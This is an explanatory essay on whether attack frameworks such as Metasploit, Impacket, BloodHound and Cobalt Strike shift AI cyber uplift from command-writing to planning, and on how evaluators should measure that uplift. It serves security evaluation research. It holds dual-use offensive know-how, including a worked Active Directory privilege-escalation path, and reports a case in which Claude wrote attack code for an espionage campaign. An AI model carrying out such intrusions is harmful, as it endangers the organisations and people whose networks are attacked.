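# Existing attack frameworks as a substitute for command-level AI skill

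## What is the claim about attack frameworks and AI?

An attack framework is a reusable software package that carries out, or helps to plan, technical steps of a computer intrusion. The best known is Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made attacks. Among the narrower tools, Impacket handles the network protocols of Windows machines, BloodHound maps who has permission to do what in an organisation's network, and command-and-control frameworks such as Cobalt Strike let an operator manage compromised machines remotely. Security testers, criminals and state hacking groups all use these tools every day. *From Promise to Peril* (2025), a paper on language models in security testing, notes that criminals and state groups adopted Cobalt Strike and Metasploit long ago.

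Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also operate such tools. Some argue that if free software already does the technical work of breaking in, AI adds most by deciding what to do next, and a model's skill at writing individual commands is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

### An intrusion as a loop

Breaking into an organisation takes many steps, and attackers seldom know the later ones at the outset. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic, describes the work as a loop. The attackers choose a task, carry it out, and update their picture of what they know and control. They repeat this until they reach the goal or run out of time.

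The 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, involved several rounds of this loop. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the sequence based on Equifax's records and interviews with its officials. On 8 March 2017 a government security team publicly identified a flaw in Apache Struts, a common package for building web applications. Two days later unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems for the flaw and found it on the portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They used exploit software from an unknown source to confirm that the server would accept their commands, but took nothing.

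On 13 May attackers entered through the same portal, in what GAO treats as a separate incident. They searched the databases they could reach and found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which they used to get into 48 unrelated databases in addition to the portal's own three. They stayed for 76 days and ran about 9,000 queries, some of which returned personal data. The breach exposed the records of at least 145.5 million people. The House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018) adds that the attackers had planted "web shells", small programs that gave them remote control.

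*Planning* means deciding which machine, account or weakness to pursue, in what order, and when to give up. *Execution* means carrying out a chosen step correctly on a particular system. Little of the execution at Equifax looks new, and the breach became so large because the attackers decided to try the passwords elsewhere, which favours the argument. The 9,000 queries fit the argument less well. Even if a tool generated many of them, somebody had to adapt them to databases that no outsider had seen before, and ready-made packages don't include the layout of one company's records.

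A language model only produces text, so it cannot go round the loop on its own. It needs a *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Moskal, Laney and colleagues (2023) built an early one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in *LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie*. Their software prompted the model to pick a tactic, then write an action, then summarise the result and judge whether the action had worked. The model kept no memory between requests, so the software had to supply the history of the attack each time.

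### Three grains of action

Whether a model "can hack" depends a good deal on the size of the action. For example, we can describe the first entry into Equifax's dispute portal at three levels of detail.

The *command level* is the most detailed. The operator supplies the exact text to type into a shell (a text window for controlling a computer) or the exact code to run. For the portal, that means a web request written so that Struts runs part of it as an instruction. *AutoAttacker* (2024), which describes an early system that used OpenAI's GPT models to attack test machines, gives two reasons why the text must be exact. A small typo can make a command fail, and the right text depends on where it is typed. In one case, GPT-4 issued an ordinary Windows command inside a Metasploit session, which did not recognise it.

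At the *module level*, the operator uses a packaged action in a framework, so somebody else has already written the web request. The operator still has to choose the package that matches the flaw, fill in settings such as the server's address, and make sure the preconditions hold, most importantly that the server runs a vulnerable version. The people who first got into Equifax seem to have worked at about this level, since their software came ready-made.

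At the *task level*, the operator states a goal, such as "gain control of the dispute portal", and software works out how to achieve it. Singer and colleagues built a system that takes such instructions from a language model and passes them to ordinary programs, which can draw on Metasploit's library.

The line between planning and execution depends on how detailed the user's instructions have to be. Someone working in Metasploit has to decide which exploit to use, which is a small piece of planning. If the same person uses a tool that accepts goals, the software chooses the exploit, and that choice becomes part of execution. A claim that planning is the scarce part is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level of detail.

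### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in order, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Attack frameworks already perform execution.
2. A language model, or a human novice, can operate the frameworks.
3. What remains scarce is planning.
4. So the uplift from AI concentrates in planning.

*Uplift* here means the increase in what an attacker can achieve with AI, compared with the same attacker using every tool available without it. If a free tool can already perform a step of an attack, a model's ability to perform the same step is not uplift in itself.

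The first premise predates language models. In 2011 Josh Corman, a security specialist, formulated "HD Moore's Law", named after Metasploit's creator. Rich (2013), in *Shattered Windows*, quotes it as "Casual Attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit". It means that what casual attackers can do depends on what other people have packaged, and Metasploit's community sometimes turned a newly public exploit into a module within hours. GAO similarly wrote in its Equifax report that off-the-shelf tools are usually enough and that attackers turn to custom-built ones when a target's defences justify the trouble. Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020), in *Automating Cyber Attacks*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judged that existing automation already met the objectives of many attackers. They added that the tools of 2020 did not develop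 new exploits by themselves, and that finding and exploiting an unknown flaw remained largely human work, so the premise is strongest for known weaknesses.

A simple early demonstration supports the second premise. Moskal and colleagues showed ChatGPT the output of a network scan of a vulnerable test machine. It summarised the scan correctly and then wrote a valid series of Metasploit instructions for breaking in. The test covered one small machine with one exposed service, so it proves little about a company network, but it does show that a 2023 model could choose and set up a module. The premise is harder to support for human novices. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a draft from a company that tests AI models for security risks, says that conventional frameworks require operators who understand their structure and can adapt them to the target. If so, it was never quite true that anyone can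 run Metasploit, and part of what AI gives a beginner is help with using the tool.

The third premise does not follow from the other two. If frameworks carry out the attack steps and anybody can run them, something else must still hold attackers back, and planning is one candidate. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in security, gives a reason to choose planning. Earlier automation mostly followed predefined workflows that people had to update by hand, whereas an AI agent can change its plan as results come in.

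But perhaps most attackers aren't held back by anything technical. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, Saxe argues that attackers take the easiest route to the outcome they want, and that most can already get there with simple phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws. If so, better planning or execution would change little for them. Buchanan and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion about the machine learning of 2020. They accepted something close to the first premise and inferred that most attackers had no obvious need for AI. An advocate of the argument has to explain why the same premise now leads to a different conclusion. The natural reply is that language models are far easier to obtain and direct than that earlier machine learning, which was complex to deploy and needed suitable data. Buchanan and colleagues allowed that more accessible techniques might change their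 conclusion.

The conclusion also depends on who the attacker is. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) examined whether help from Meta's Llama 3 model made novice and experienced hackers faster or more skilled. An expert already knows how to plan an intrusion, so help with planning would mainly let them work faster or attack more targets at once. Only a novice might carry out an attack that would not have happened without that help.

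### A strong and a weak version

The *weak version* of the claim is that command-level skill matters less than planning in assessing how dangerous a model is. The *strong version* is that assessors can ignore command-level skill.

The weak and strong versions of the claim need very different amounts of evidence. The weak version can be true despite exceptions, such as a target where no packaged exploit works and somebody has to write code on the spot, but the strong version is false if the exceptions include targets that matter. The strong version also requires a clean separation between planning and execution, which is doubtful. An attacker whose exploit fails has to work out whether the idea was wrong or only the wording of the command, and that takes some command-level understanding. Singer and colleagues point out that a botched exploit loses one machine and also hides whatever lay beyond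 it, so the attacker makes the next plan knowing less about the network.

No work discussed here states the strong version outright. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), on an operation that ran through the company's coding agent Claude Code, comes close with its claim that cyber capability increasingly comes from "orchestration of commodity resources rather than technical innovation". But that claim is about tools, and an attacker without novel tools can still depend on a model that writes correct commands. The same report describes Claude writing attack code for particular targets. Irregular goes further in one respect by treating orchestration (sequencing, adapting and coordinating many actions towards a goal) as what separates real operational capability from technical proficiency, though it still keeps tests of single skills as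 a baseline.

The weak version fits better with *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025), a review of two years of research on AI and penetration testing, the practice of attacking a network with its owner's consent. Happe and Cito think off-the-shelf models know enough about hacking but are unreliable, lose track of long attacks, and struggle with overall strategy. They also argue that much of a tester's work, including strategy, is pattern-matching, because corporate networks resemble one another. Over 90% of the Global Fortune 1000 companies, for example, rely on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users, computers and permissions. If a plan is mostly a familiar pattern, then planning is not a rare talent, and models may learn it as readily as they learned commands.

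Others see skill and knowledge as the barrier. Schneier, a veteran writer on security, recalls in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) that causing damage by hacking once required real skill. Then came "script kiddies", who ran other people's tools with little understanding, and the number of potential attackers grew. He expects AI, as a "universal adviser", to increase that number much faster. Schneier thus grants that tools replaced skill, which is close to the first premise, but he sees AI as a continuation of the same process and gives planning no special place. Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, list more things that used to be scarce. SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats* quotes them naming highly educated operators, multidisciplinary teams, mature targeting and a well-resourced sponsor.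 Their list therefore covers technical knowledge and planning, but also money.

The two camps may be closer than they sound. Moskal and colleagues observe that unskilled attackers copy and paste commands whose effects they barely understand, and that they chain fewer steps together as a result. In this account, bad planning results from missing technical knowledge. A framework saves users from writing an exploit but doesn't give them an understanding of what the exploit did, so users who lack that understanding can only guess what to do next.

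### What turns on it

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, gave three leading language models 100 narrow technical requests. The models agreed to help about nine times in ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55% of the requests correctly, GPT-4 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33%. None of the requests concerned getting into a network or *lateral movement*, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate, because users still needed technical knowledge to benefit from the answers and because the help sped up known techniques without creating new ones. They want evaluators to compare models with attackers' existing tools and with attackers who have no AI.

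Other evaluators have moved towards testing whole operations. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE project, combined multiple-choice questions with trials in a simulated network. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored above 90% on the questions, and other models acted as attackers in the trials. The researchers wanted to get past all-or-nothing puzzles such as capture-the-flag contests, where players solve security exercises to recover a hidden string. Irregular tests single skills, then sequences of steps, then full campaigns with dead ends and several possible routes. (Its "task level" means one isolated skill, such as writing code, so it is closer to the command level as defined above.) An evaluator who believed the strong version of the claim could drop the single-skill tests, while one who believed the weak version would keep them but give them less weight.

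The argument also affects how to interpret a low score. Suppose a model gets half its commands wrong. If technical knowledge is the barrier to an attack, that score is somewhat reassuring, because a novice won't know which commands to trust. If the argument about frameworks is right, the score offers little reassurance, because the model can use packaged attacks that other people have debugged, and its command errors may never matter. To find out, an evaluator has to give the model the frameworks and see how far it gets. The result matters most for small models that run on personal computers, which Schneier expects people to share without guardrails, as they once shared script-kiddie tools.

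## What do the frameworks automate, and what do they leave to the operator?

In the argument's first premise, attack frameworks are software that carries out steps, which describes some of them much better than others. Metasploit and Impacket mostly carry out steps, while BloodHound mostly does planning. Command-and-control frameworks keep a channel open to compromised machines and leave much of the work to the operator.

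### Metasploit

H. D. Moore released Metasploit in 2003. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and still offers the main version for free. Metasploit contains more than 2,000 exploits (programs that use a flaw to get into a system) and nearly 600 payloads (programs that run once the exploit has worked). A payload might open a remote command window. Other modules scan networks or collect information.

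The operator chooses an exploit and a payload and runs them together. The module's developer has already done the hardest part, which is working out exactly what data to send and how to make the target run the payload without crashing, so the operator doesn't need to know those details.

But the user still needs to know something about the target. Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap-Up 12/19/2025* (2025) describes a change to the module for React2Shell, a serious flaw in a common package for building websites. The module's default payload suited one type of processor and relied on a download program that the target might not have. The developers switched the default to a different processor type and to a payload that needs only Node.js, which these targets are more likely to have. Before the change, a novice could have picked the right exploit for a vulnerable server, accepted the defaults and failed.

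That novice would then have had to work out why. When an exploit runs and no connection comes back, the server may not be vulnerable, a firewall may have blocked it, or the payload may be incompatible with the machine. Metasploit can check for some of these causes, but the operator often has to tell them apart to choose the next step.

The developers keep moving work from the operator into the software. According to Rapid7's *Metasploit 2025 Annual Wrap-Up* (2026), 66 people contributed to the project in 2025, 41 of them for the first time, and it gained 139 new modules. One of these modules attacks badly configured certificate templates in Active Directory (a certificate can prove identity, much as a password does). The attack takes several error-prone manual steps with other tools, but with this module the operator fills in the settings, runs it, and receives a certificate that gives higher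 privileges.

The attacker must still control an account that can modify a second account, and the second account must have permission to request the certificate. A companion module finds the faulty templates, and new library code checks whether a given user holds a given right. Rapid7 also describes groundwork for a module that would examine a compromised machine and recommend ways of keeping access to it. That involves a small amount of planning, so even Metasploit isn't purely a tool for execution.

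Metasploit's library also has gaps. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploits, found that a third of the new vulnerabilities ransomware groups were known to have used in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. The groups must have had code for those flaws that ordinary Metasploit users could not download.

### Impacket

Impacket is a free Python library that came out of Core Security, a company that sold a commercial rival to Metasploit. It implements the protocols that Windows machines use to share files, check logins and manage one another remotely, so a program on the attacker's computer can communicate with a Windows server as another Windows machine would.

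Impacket includes ready-made scripts, some for running a command on a remote machine and others for extracting stored password data. Without it, an attacker on a non-Windows computer would have to know the format of each message and the order of each login exchange, or find another tool that handles them.

Most of these scripts need a username with a password, or a stolen equivalent, whereas many Metasploit exploits break in through a flaw. For the more powerful functions, the account must also have administrator rights on the target. The operator supplies the credentials and decides where to try them. A login can fail because the password is out of date, the account lacks the necessary rights, or the network blocks the protocol, and each cause calls for a different response.

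Impacket's remote-execution scripts handle the protocol work of delivering a command, but the operator still has to write the command. An AI model that could choose the right script and the right machine, but couldn't write a working Windows command, would get only part of the benefit.

### BloodHound

Andy Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder, three professional penetration testers, released BloodHound in 2016. A collection program queries Active Directory for users, groups, machines and permissions, and BloodHound turns the results into a graph in which each user, group or machine is a point. An arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first has a way to take control of the second or gain its privileges.

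Suppose attackers have taken over the account of Ana, a saleswoman at an invented company. They want the rights of the Domain Admins, the group that controls the whole Active Directory domain. The graph contains these arrows:

| From | To | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sales | Ana is a member of the group |
| Sales | PC-7 | The group has administrator rights on the machine |
| Sales | PRINT-1 | The group has administrator rights on the machine |
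| PC-7 | Ben | Ben is logged in, so his credentials may be on the machine |
| PRINT-1 | Dan | Dan is logged in |
| Ben | Help Desk | Ben is a member |
| Dan | Backup Team | Dan is a member |
| Help Desk | Carla | The group may reset Carla's password |
| Backup Team | FILE-2 | The group has administrator rights on the machine |
| FILE-2 | Carla | Carla is logged in |
| Carla | Domain Admins | Carla is a member |

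A shortest-path search works outwards from Ana. It reaches Sales after one arrow, PC-7 and PRINT-1 after two, Ben and Dan after three, Help Desk and Backup Team after four, and FILE-2 and Carla after five. It reaches Domain Admins after six and stops, having found the route Ana, Sales, PC-7, Ben, Help Desk, Carla, Domain Admins. The other route, through PRINT-1 and FILE-2, takes seven arrows.

Three of the six arrows are group memberships, which need no action. The other three require the operator to get into PC-7 as an administrator, take Ben's credentials from it, and reset Carla's password. A person with a list of permissions could have worked this out by hand for the eleven names in the table, but almost nobody could do it for a company with 20,000 accounts and permissions that have piled up over fifteen years.

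BloodHound mostly automates planning, since it picks the attack route but doesn't carry out the steps along it. If free software already does a large part of planning, then planning as a whole can't be the skill that remains scarce, and a model that picks the same route as BloodHound adds very little.

Still, BloodHound does only part of the planning. Its map is a snapshot, and Ben may have logged off since the collector ran. A simple count of arrows also treats them all as equal, although group membership requires no action and taking credentials from a well-protected machine may fail. The map covers permissions and logins, so a forgotten web server with an unpatched flaw may not appear. The operator has to choose the goal, judge which arrows are realistic, and decide when to abandon a route. For each arrow that requires an action, the operator also needs a command or a tool such as Impacket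 or Metasploit to carry it out.

### Command-and-control frameworks

Raphael Mudge created Cobalt Strike in 2012. He had earlier written Armitage, a graphical front end for Metasploit that displays targets and recommends exploits. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product, but criminals use stolen or "cracked" copies. Its central part is Beacon, a small program that the operator installs on a compromised machine. According to *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, Beacon runs commands, transfers and runs files, and manages the files on the machine.

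A command-and-control framework automates the connection to compromised machines more fully than it automates what the attacker does with that connection. It provides the remote-control program, keeps it in contact with a server, and tracks dozens of machines at once. It doesn't provide initial access, which has to come from an exploit, a stolen password or a deceived employee. Cobalt Strike packages many common follow-up actions, but for anything else the operator has to type a command, and Beacon passes it on whether or not it makes sense.

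MITRE's Caldera, also free, automates more. MITRE built it so that defenders could rehearse attacks without hiring a team of testers. Like Cobalt Strike, it runs small programs on the target machines, but it also has a library of actions and a planner that selects among them. In principle, the user can set up an exercise, start it and let it run without intervening.

In *From Sands to Mansions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) doubt that this amounts to much planning. They class Caldera as a "procedural" tool, which runs actions in sequence from human-written playbooks without explicitly modelling how one step makes the next possible. Their example of a pointless sequence is an attack that gains administrator rights only to open the Windows calculator. They say Metasploit does even less to connect steps, since it runs each technique in isolation. So a user can have all four kinds of tool and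 still lack something that connects them.

### Automated planning before language models

Researchers have been trying to build the missing connection since the 1990s. Their programs could produce good plans, but most required far more information about the network than an intruder has.

#### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows the sequences of steps by which someone could reach a goal, given a list of machines, flaws and connections. *HARMer* (Enoch, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier work on these graphs. An early tool by Phillips and Swiler looked for paths likely to succeed or to require little effort from the attacker. Sheyner and colleagues later generated the graphs automatically, using software that explores the states a system can reach, and calculated the smallest sets of attack steps a defender would have to prevent.

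These tools suited defenders, who can list their own machines and flaws. Even for them, attack graphs had two drawbacks, according to Enoch and colleagues. The graphs showed possible paths but not which one an attacker would take, and their size could grow exponentially with the network. For example, each point in a graph might stand for everything the attacker holds at one moment. With 20 things that the attacker either has or lacks, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million.

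BloodHound avoids the problem because each point is a single user, group or machine, so 20 of them make 20 points. But a simple path can't represent a step that needs two separate things at once, such as a password from one machine and a network connection from another.

#### Classical planning

Classical planning, an older branch of AI, handles such combined conditions well. Wang and colleagues define a planning problem as a tuple (P, A, I, G), where P is a set of statements that can be true or false, A is a set of actions, I is the initial state and G is the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can run, and effects, which become true afterwards. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from I to G.

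In the invented company, the action of taking Ben's credentials would have two preconditions, "the attacker is an administrator on PC-7" and "Ben is logged in to PC-7". Its effect would be "the attacker has Ben's credentials". The planner searches for a chain of actions in which the initial facts and the effects of earlier actions satisfy the preconditions of later ones.

Enoch and colleagues recount that Boddy and colleagues used this method to predict an adversary's course of action. Obes and colleagues described hosts, vulnerabilities and exploits in a standard planning language and built the resulting planner into a penetration-testing tool. Software was therefore choosing exploits and putting them in order more than a decade before ChatGPT.

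The basic method assumes that the starting state is known and that every action has its stated effect. Sarraute and colleagues relaxed the second assumption by giving each action a probability of success. The assumption of a known starting state is harder to drop, and recent work still relies on it. Wang and colleagues used language models to turn five existing attack tools into more than 5,500 actions with preconditions and effects, which a classical planner then chained together. Their system must be given the network's layout, operating systems, installed software and flaws in advance. Users rehearsing attacks on their own test network can supply this information, but an intruder seldom has it.

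#### Planning without a full map

Sarraute and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require certainty about the network, the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The planner doesn't know the true state *s*, for example which software each machine runs. It holds a belief *b*, which gives every possible state a probability. After it takes action *a* and sees observation *o*, it updates the belief:

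b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The new probability of each state is proportional to its previous probability multiplied by how likely the observation is in that state. The planner then searches for the actions with the highest expected reward, including the value of the information they might provide.

Suppose a server has a 50% chance of being vulnerable. A successful exploit earns 10 points and a failed one loses 4, so attacking immediately yields an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 points. Scanning first subtracts half a point. The scan returns "vulnerable" for 90% of vulnerable servers and 20% of safe ones, so a "vulnerable" result raises the probability that the server is vulnerable to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. Attacking only after that result yields an average of 0.45 × 10 − 0.10 × 4 − 0.5 = 3.6 points, so the planner should scan first.

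This is much closer to what an intruder does, since it covers when to look, when to act and when to give up. But the computation required grows very quickly with the size of the network. Ten machines with four possible configurations each already give 4¹⁰ states, again about a million, and the planner has to handle probabilities over all of them. Somebody also has to supply those probabilities. A human tester relies on a rough sense of what company networks usually look like, which is hard to write down as a table of numbers.

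#### Caldera's planners

According to Enoch and colleagues, the research behind Caldera drew on classical planning, Markov decision processes and Monte Carlo simulation, which tries many random continuations and compares the results. The software starts from a machine it already controls and gathers information about the network as it goes. Users mostly encounter its simpler planners, which follow rules. An action becomes available once earlier actions have collected the facts it needs, such as a username, and the planner works through the available actions in a set order.

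Caldera can therefore start without a complete map. But it can use only the actions in its library, and it can extract information only from output that somebody has written code to interpret. A rule-based planner cannot work out what an unexpected error means.

Enoch and colleagues concluded in 2020 that researchers had proposed many planning methods but had used only a few to automate attacks, and that others had not been used in real networks. Their own system, HARMer, collected data with ordinary scanning tools, built a model of the network and chose an attack path using security metrics. They ran it on Amazon's cloud service and in an enterprise network. Happe and Cito cite a survey of offensive AI, first published in 2021, which held that the technology wasn't mature enough to carry out attacks without human supervision.

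This history narrows the argument's third premise. Software could plan routes from a complete and accurate map long before language models. The unsolved problem was planning with a partial map, unfamiliar output and tools that fail for unclear reasons. If language models add something new to planning, it is most likely in these conditions, where planning depends on reading the results of execution.

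### How often the tools turn up in real intrusions

Recent figures cover some of these tools much better than others. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) draws on 661 cases the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Impacket's various scripts, counted together, ranked first among attackers' tools. They made up 36% of all tools (not of cases), and their use rose by 83% in a year. Cobalt Strike barely made the top 35.

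Mandiant found the same decline in Cobalt Strike. Beacon appeared in 24% of its investigations in 2020 and 28% in 2021, then in 15%, 10%, 5% and 2% over the next four years. It had been the malware family Mandiant saw most often for five years, but fell to fourth in 2025. The leading family that year appeared in only 3.2% of investigations, so no other program has become as common as Beacon once was. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, still names Beacon among the malware most often associated with activity after a break-in.

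Much of the growth has been in ordinary administration software. Companies use remote monitoring and management tools to look after their computers from a distance, and an attacker who installs one gets most of what a command-and-control framework offers. Huntress' *2026 Cyber Threat Report* (2026) reports that such abuse rose 277% in a year. The increase was from 7% of the incidents Huntress observed in 2024 to about a quarter in 2025, according to the trade publication Channel Dive (2026).

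These tools require even less of the operator than Cobalt Strike does. Red Canary's *2026 Threat Detection Report* (2026) notes that attackers don't have to write any code and can keep access to a machine by ticking a box. One such program, NetSupport Manager, rose from seventh to fourth in the company's list of the ten most common threats. The list doesn't include Metasploit, Impacket, BloodHound or Cobalt Strike.

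This doesn't contradict the Sophos figures, because the two companies count different things. Red Canary's *Top threats* ranks threats by the share of customers affected and leaves out confirmed security tests. Fake browser updates and password-stealing programs hit many customers, and a security team may stop them before an attacker uses Impacket. Sophos's investigators mostly deal with attacks that have gone further. LevelBlue's *TTP Briefing* (2026), which also draws on incident response, lists another set of tools for the second quarter of 2026, including the password-stealing tool Mimikatz, the testing toolkit Kali and the remote-access program AnyDesk.

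Use of BloodHound is especially hard to count. Its collector runs against the victim's network, but the attacker can study the resulting graph on a private computer, where no investigator will see it.

How attackers first get in also affects how much each tool matters. Sophos traced 67% of its cases to compromised identity, such as stolen or guessed passwords, and only 16% to exploited vulnerabilities. Impacket's popularity makes sense given those figures, because it is useful to somebody who already has a password. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), however, exploits were the most common way in, at 32%. Client size may explain part of the gap, since 84% of the organisations in Sophos's data had fewer than 1,000 employees.

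On the whole, the figures support a general form of the first premise. Attackers rely heavily on software other people wrote, and when one product declines they have plenty of others. The figures don't measure the operators' skill, because an expert and a beginner can leave the same Impacket script in the logs.

### The Conti playbook

Internal training material leaked from the criminal group Conti in 2021 gives a better idea of what less skilled operators needed. Conti broke into organisations, encrypted their files and demanded payment. A disgruntled member published the material, and Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, translated it from Russian. The security company ReliaQuest describes the material as almost step by step and says Conti had shut down by May 2022.

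The playbook centres on Cobalt Strike, and the leak included what appeared to be a cracked copy that worked well. It also covers Armitage and several programs for exploring Active Directory, and borrows heavily from an existing Russian manual on attacking Active Directory networks. Cisco Talos judged the instructions thorough enough for people with little experience to compromise a large company's network. The leaker seems to have been a young, low-ranking member who denied being a penetration tester. According to posts on criminal forums, Conti paid its testers about $1,500, which other criminals thought was poor.

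This partly supports the argument. Conti evidently expected low-paid, inexperienced workers to get results with packaged tools. But the workers also needed a manual, so the tools alone weren't enough. Dark Reading's *Translated Ransomware Playbook Gives Rare Insight into Gang's Operation* reports that, according to experts, even criminals need very simple instructions to get through a complex attack.

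The Conti manual covered both planning and execution. It described where companies keep their valuable data and how to find the people with administrator access, including by looking up job titles on LinkedIn. It also gave detailed directions for using the tools. Conti's managers were well placed to know what their workers found difficult, and they treated execution as a gap too.

The playbook is weaker evidence about whether attackers succeeded. Talos wrote that amateurs *could* follow it, but the leak doesn't record how many did so successfully or how often they got stuck. References to team leads and group chats suggest that beginners could ask a more experienced colleague when something went wrong. A colleague, and at least sometimes a language model, can read an unexpected error message and suggest what to try next, which a written manual can't do.

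## How should AI uplift be measured when the tools are already free?

Conti's recruits had Cobalt Strike, a manual and more experienced colleagues. To measure what a language model would have added, an evaluator would have to compare recruits who had these resources with recruits who had both the resources and the model. A comparison with people who had no tools would not show how much the model adds to what recruits already had.

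The measured uplift from an AI model can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose a beginner breaks into a test network 1% of the time with no tools, 20% of the time with free attack frameworks such as Metasploit, and 25% of the time with the frameworks and an AI model. The frameworks and the model together add 24 percentage points, but the model accounts for only 5 of them. An evaluator who doesn't test the frameworks alone would wrongly credit the model with the other 19.

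A fair baseline needs a control group that has practised with the tools. People who first see Metasploit an hour before the test will do worse than a criminal who has practised for months, which makes the AI look more useful than it is. The baseline should also include whatever real attackers can get, such as cracked copies of commercial software and leaked manuals.

According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), AI evaluators mostly use "uplift" to mean any change in human performance from having AI, while safety researchers use it to mean a gain in capability that may create risk. The paper recommends that each study name the AI system, the outcome, the people it covers and the counterfactual (what those people would have used otherwise).

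In Meta's test of Llama 3, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, 62 volunteers, half of them security experts, spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with a search engine and the model. The first hour is a reasonable baseline for what someone can pick up in that time without the model, because a search engine leads to free tools and tutorials. But everyone used the model second, after an hour of practice, so any improvement could have come from the practice or from an easier second challenge.

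### The choice of attacker

AI uplift needs a separate baseline for each type of attacker, because a novice, a criminal affiliate and a state hacking team get different results from the same free tool, such as Metasploit. The novice may not know which module to choose. The affiliate, who breaks into companies with a ransomware group's software in return for a share of the proceeds, may also have a playbook and stolen passwords. A state team can have specialists and exploits that aren't public. The same model could therefore add a lot for one and almost nothing for another.

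Some evidence comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking competition with 36 challenges, described in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026). The analysis covered 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%, and the best human team beat the best AI team. Speed showed the opposite pattern, with AI teams slightly slower on average among all teams that solved anything, but the top AI teams finishing several times faster than the top human teams.

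This fits the idea that AI gives beginners new abilities and saves experts time. But the teams chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Competition challenges are also much tidier than a company's network.

*Script Kiddie Uplift* studied only novices. Its 38 participants made 101 attempts at eight simple offensive tasks, and those who had AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. The tasks were deliberately within a novice's reach, so the result applies to attacks a script kiddie might try and is weak evidence about long intrusions.

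Success rates also miss attackers who simply do more. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) therefore measures "volume uplift" as a ratio:

(attempts per attacker with AI × number of attackers with AI) / (attempts per attacker at baseline × number of attackers at baseline)

If AI doubled the number of attackers and each made 1.5 times as many attempts, volume uplift would be 3, even if no attacker became better at breaking in. In the paper's estimates, volume uplift was largest for phishing by the least capable attackers and for data breaches by the tier just above them. For espionage by the most capable tier, the estimated number of attacks fell. The paper also considers "target uplift", where attackers who used to pick small victims move on to richer and perhaps better-defended ones, but it has no simple equation for that.

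Skill is also becoming harder to infer from what attackers do. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) describes a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. The least skilled users used about 16 different attack techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concluded that AI now performs technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. That is plausible, but the study has no comparison group, and a novice with a few packaged tools can also use many techniques.

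### A model with two probabilities

A simple model makes the claim about planning and execution easier to test. All its numbers are invented. Suppose an attack has *n* steps. At each step, the attacker chooses well with probability *d* and executes the choice correctly with probability *e*, and a single failure ends the attack. The chance of success is

(d × e)ⁿ

Suppose an attack has eight steps, and the attacker chooses well 70% of the time (*d* = 0.7) and, with reliable tools, executes correctly 95% of the time (*e* = 0.95). Each step works 66.5% of the time, and all eight work about 4% of the time. The table compares this attacker with one who chooses equally well but executes correctly only 60% of the time.

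| Starting point | Success at the start | After better choices | After better execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.7, e = 0.95 | 4% | 44% (d = 0.95) | 6% (e = 1) |
| d = 0.7, e = 0.6 | 0.1% | 1% (d = 0.95) | 4% (e = 0.95) |

With reliable tools, better choices raise the attacker's success rate from 4% to 44%, while perfect execution adds only about two percentage points. With unreliable execution, the success rate is still about 1% even with better choices, and better execution raises it more.

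Planning and execution count equally in the formula. Raising *d* from 0.7 to 0.95 multiplies success by (0.95 / 0.7)⁸, or about 11.5, whatever the value of *e*. Raising *e* from 0.6 to 0.95 multiplies it by about 39. The bigger gain comes from whichever probability has more room to rise, so AI adds most through planning only where tools have already made execution reliable.

Retries can make each step more reliable. If an attacker with *e* = 0.6 can try each step three times, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. The chance of completing all eight steps then rises from 0.1% to about 3%, and better choices would raise it to about 39%. Retries therefore favour the claim if failed attempts have no consequences, but against an active defender, a failed attempt can raise an alarm. The tries may also not be independent, since a model that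 misunderstands a tool can make the same mistake three times.

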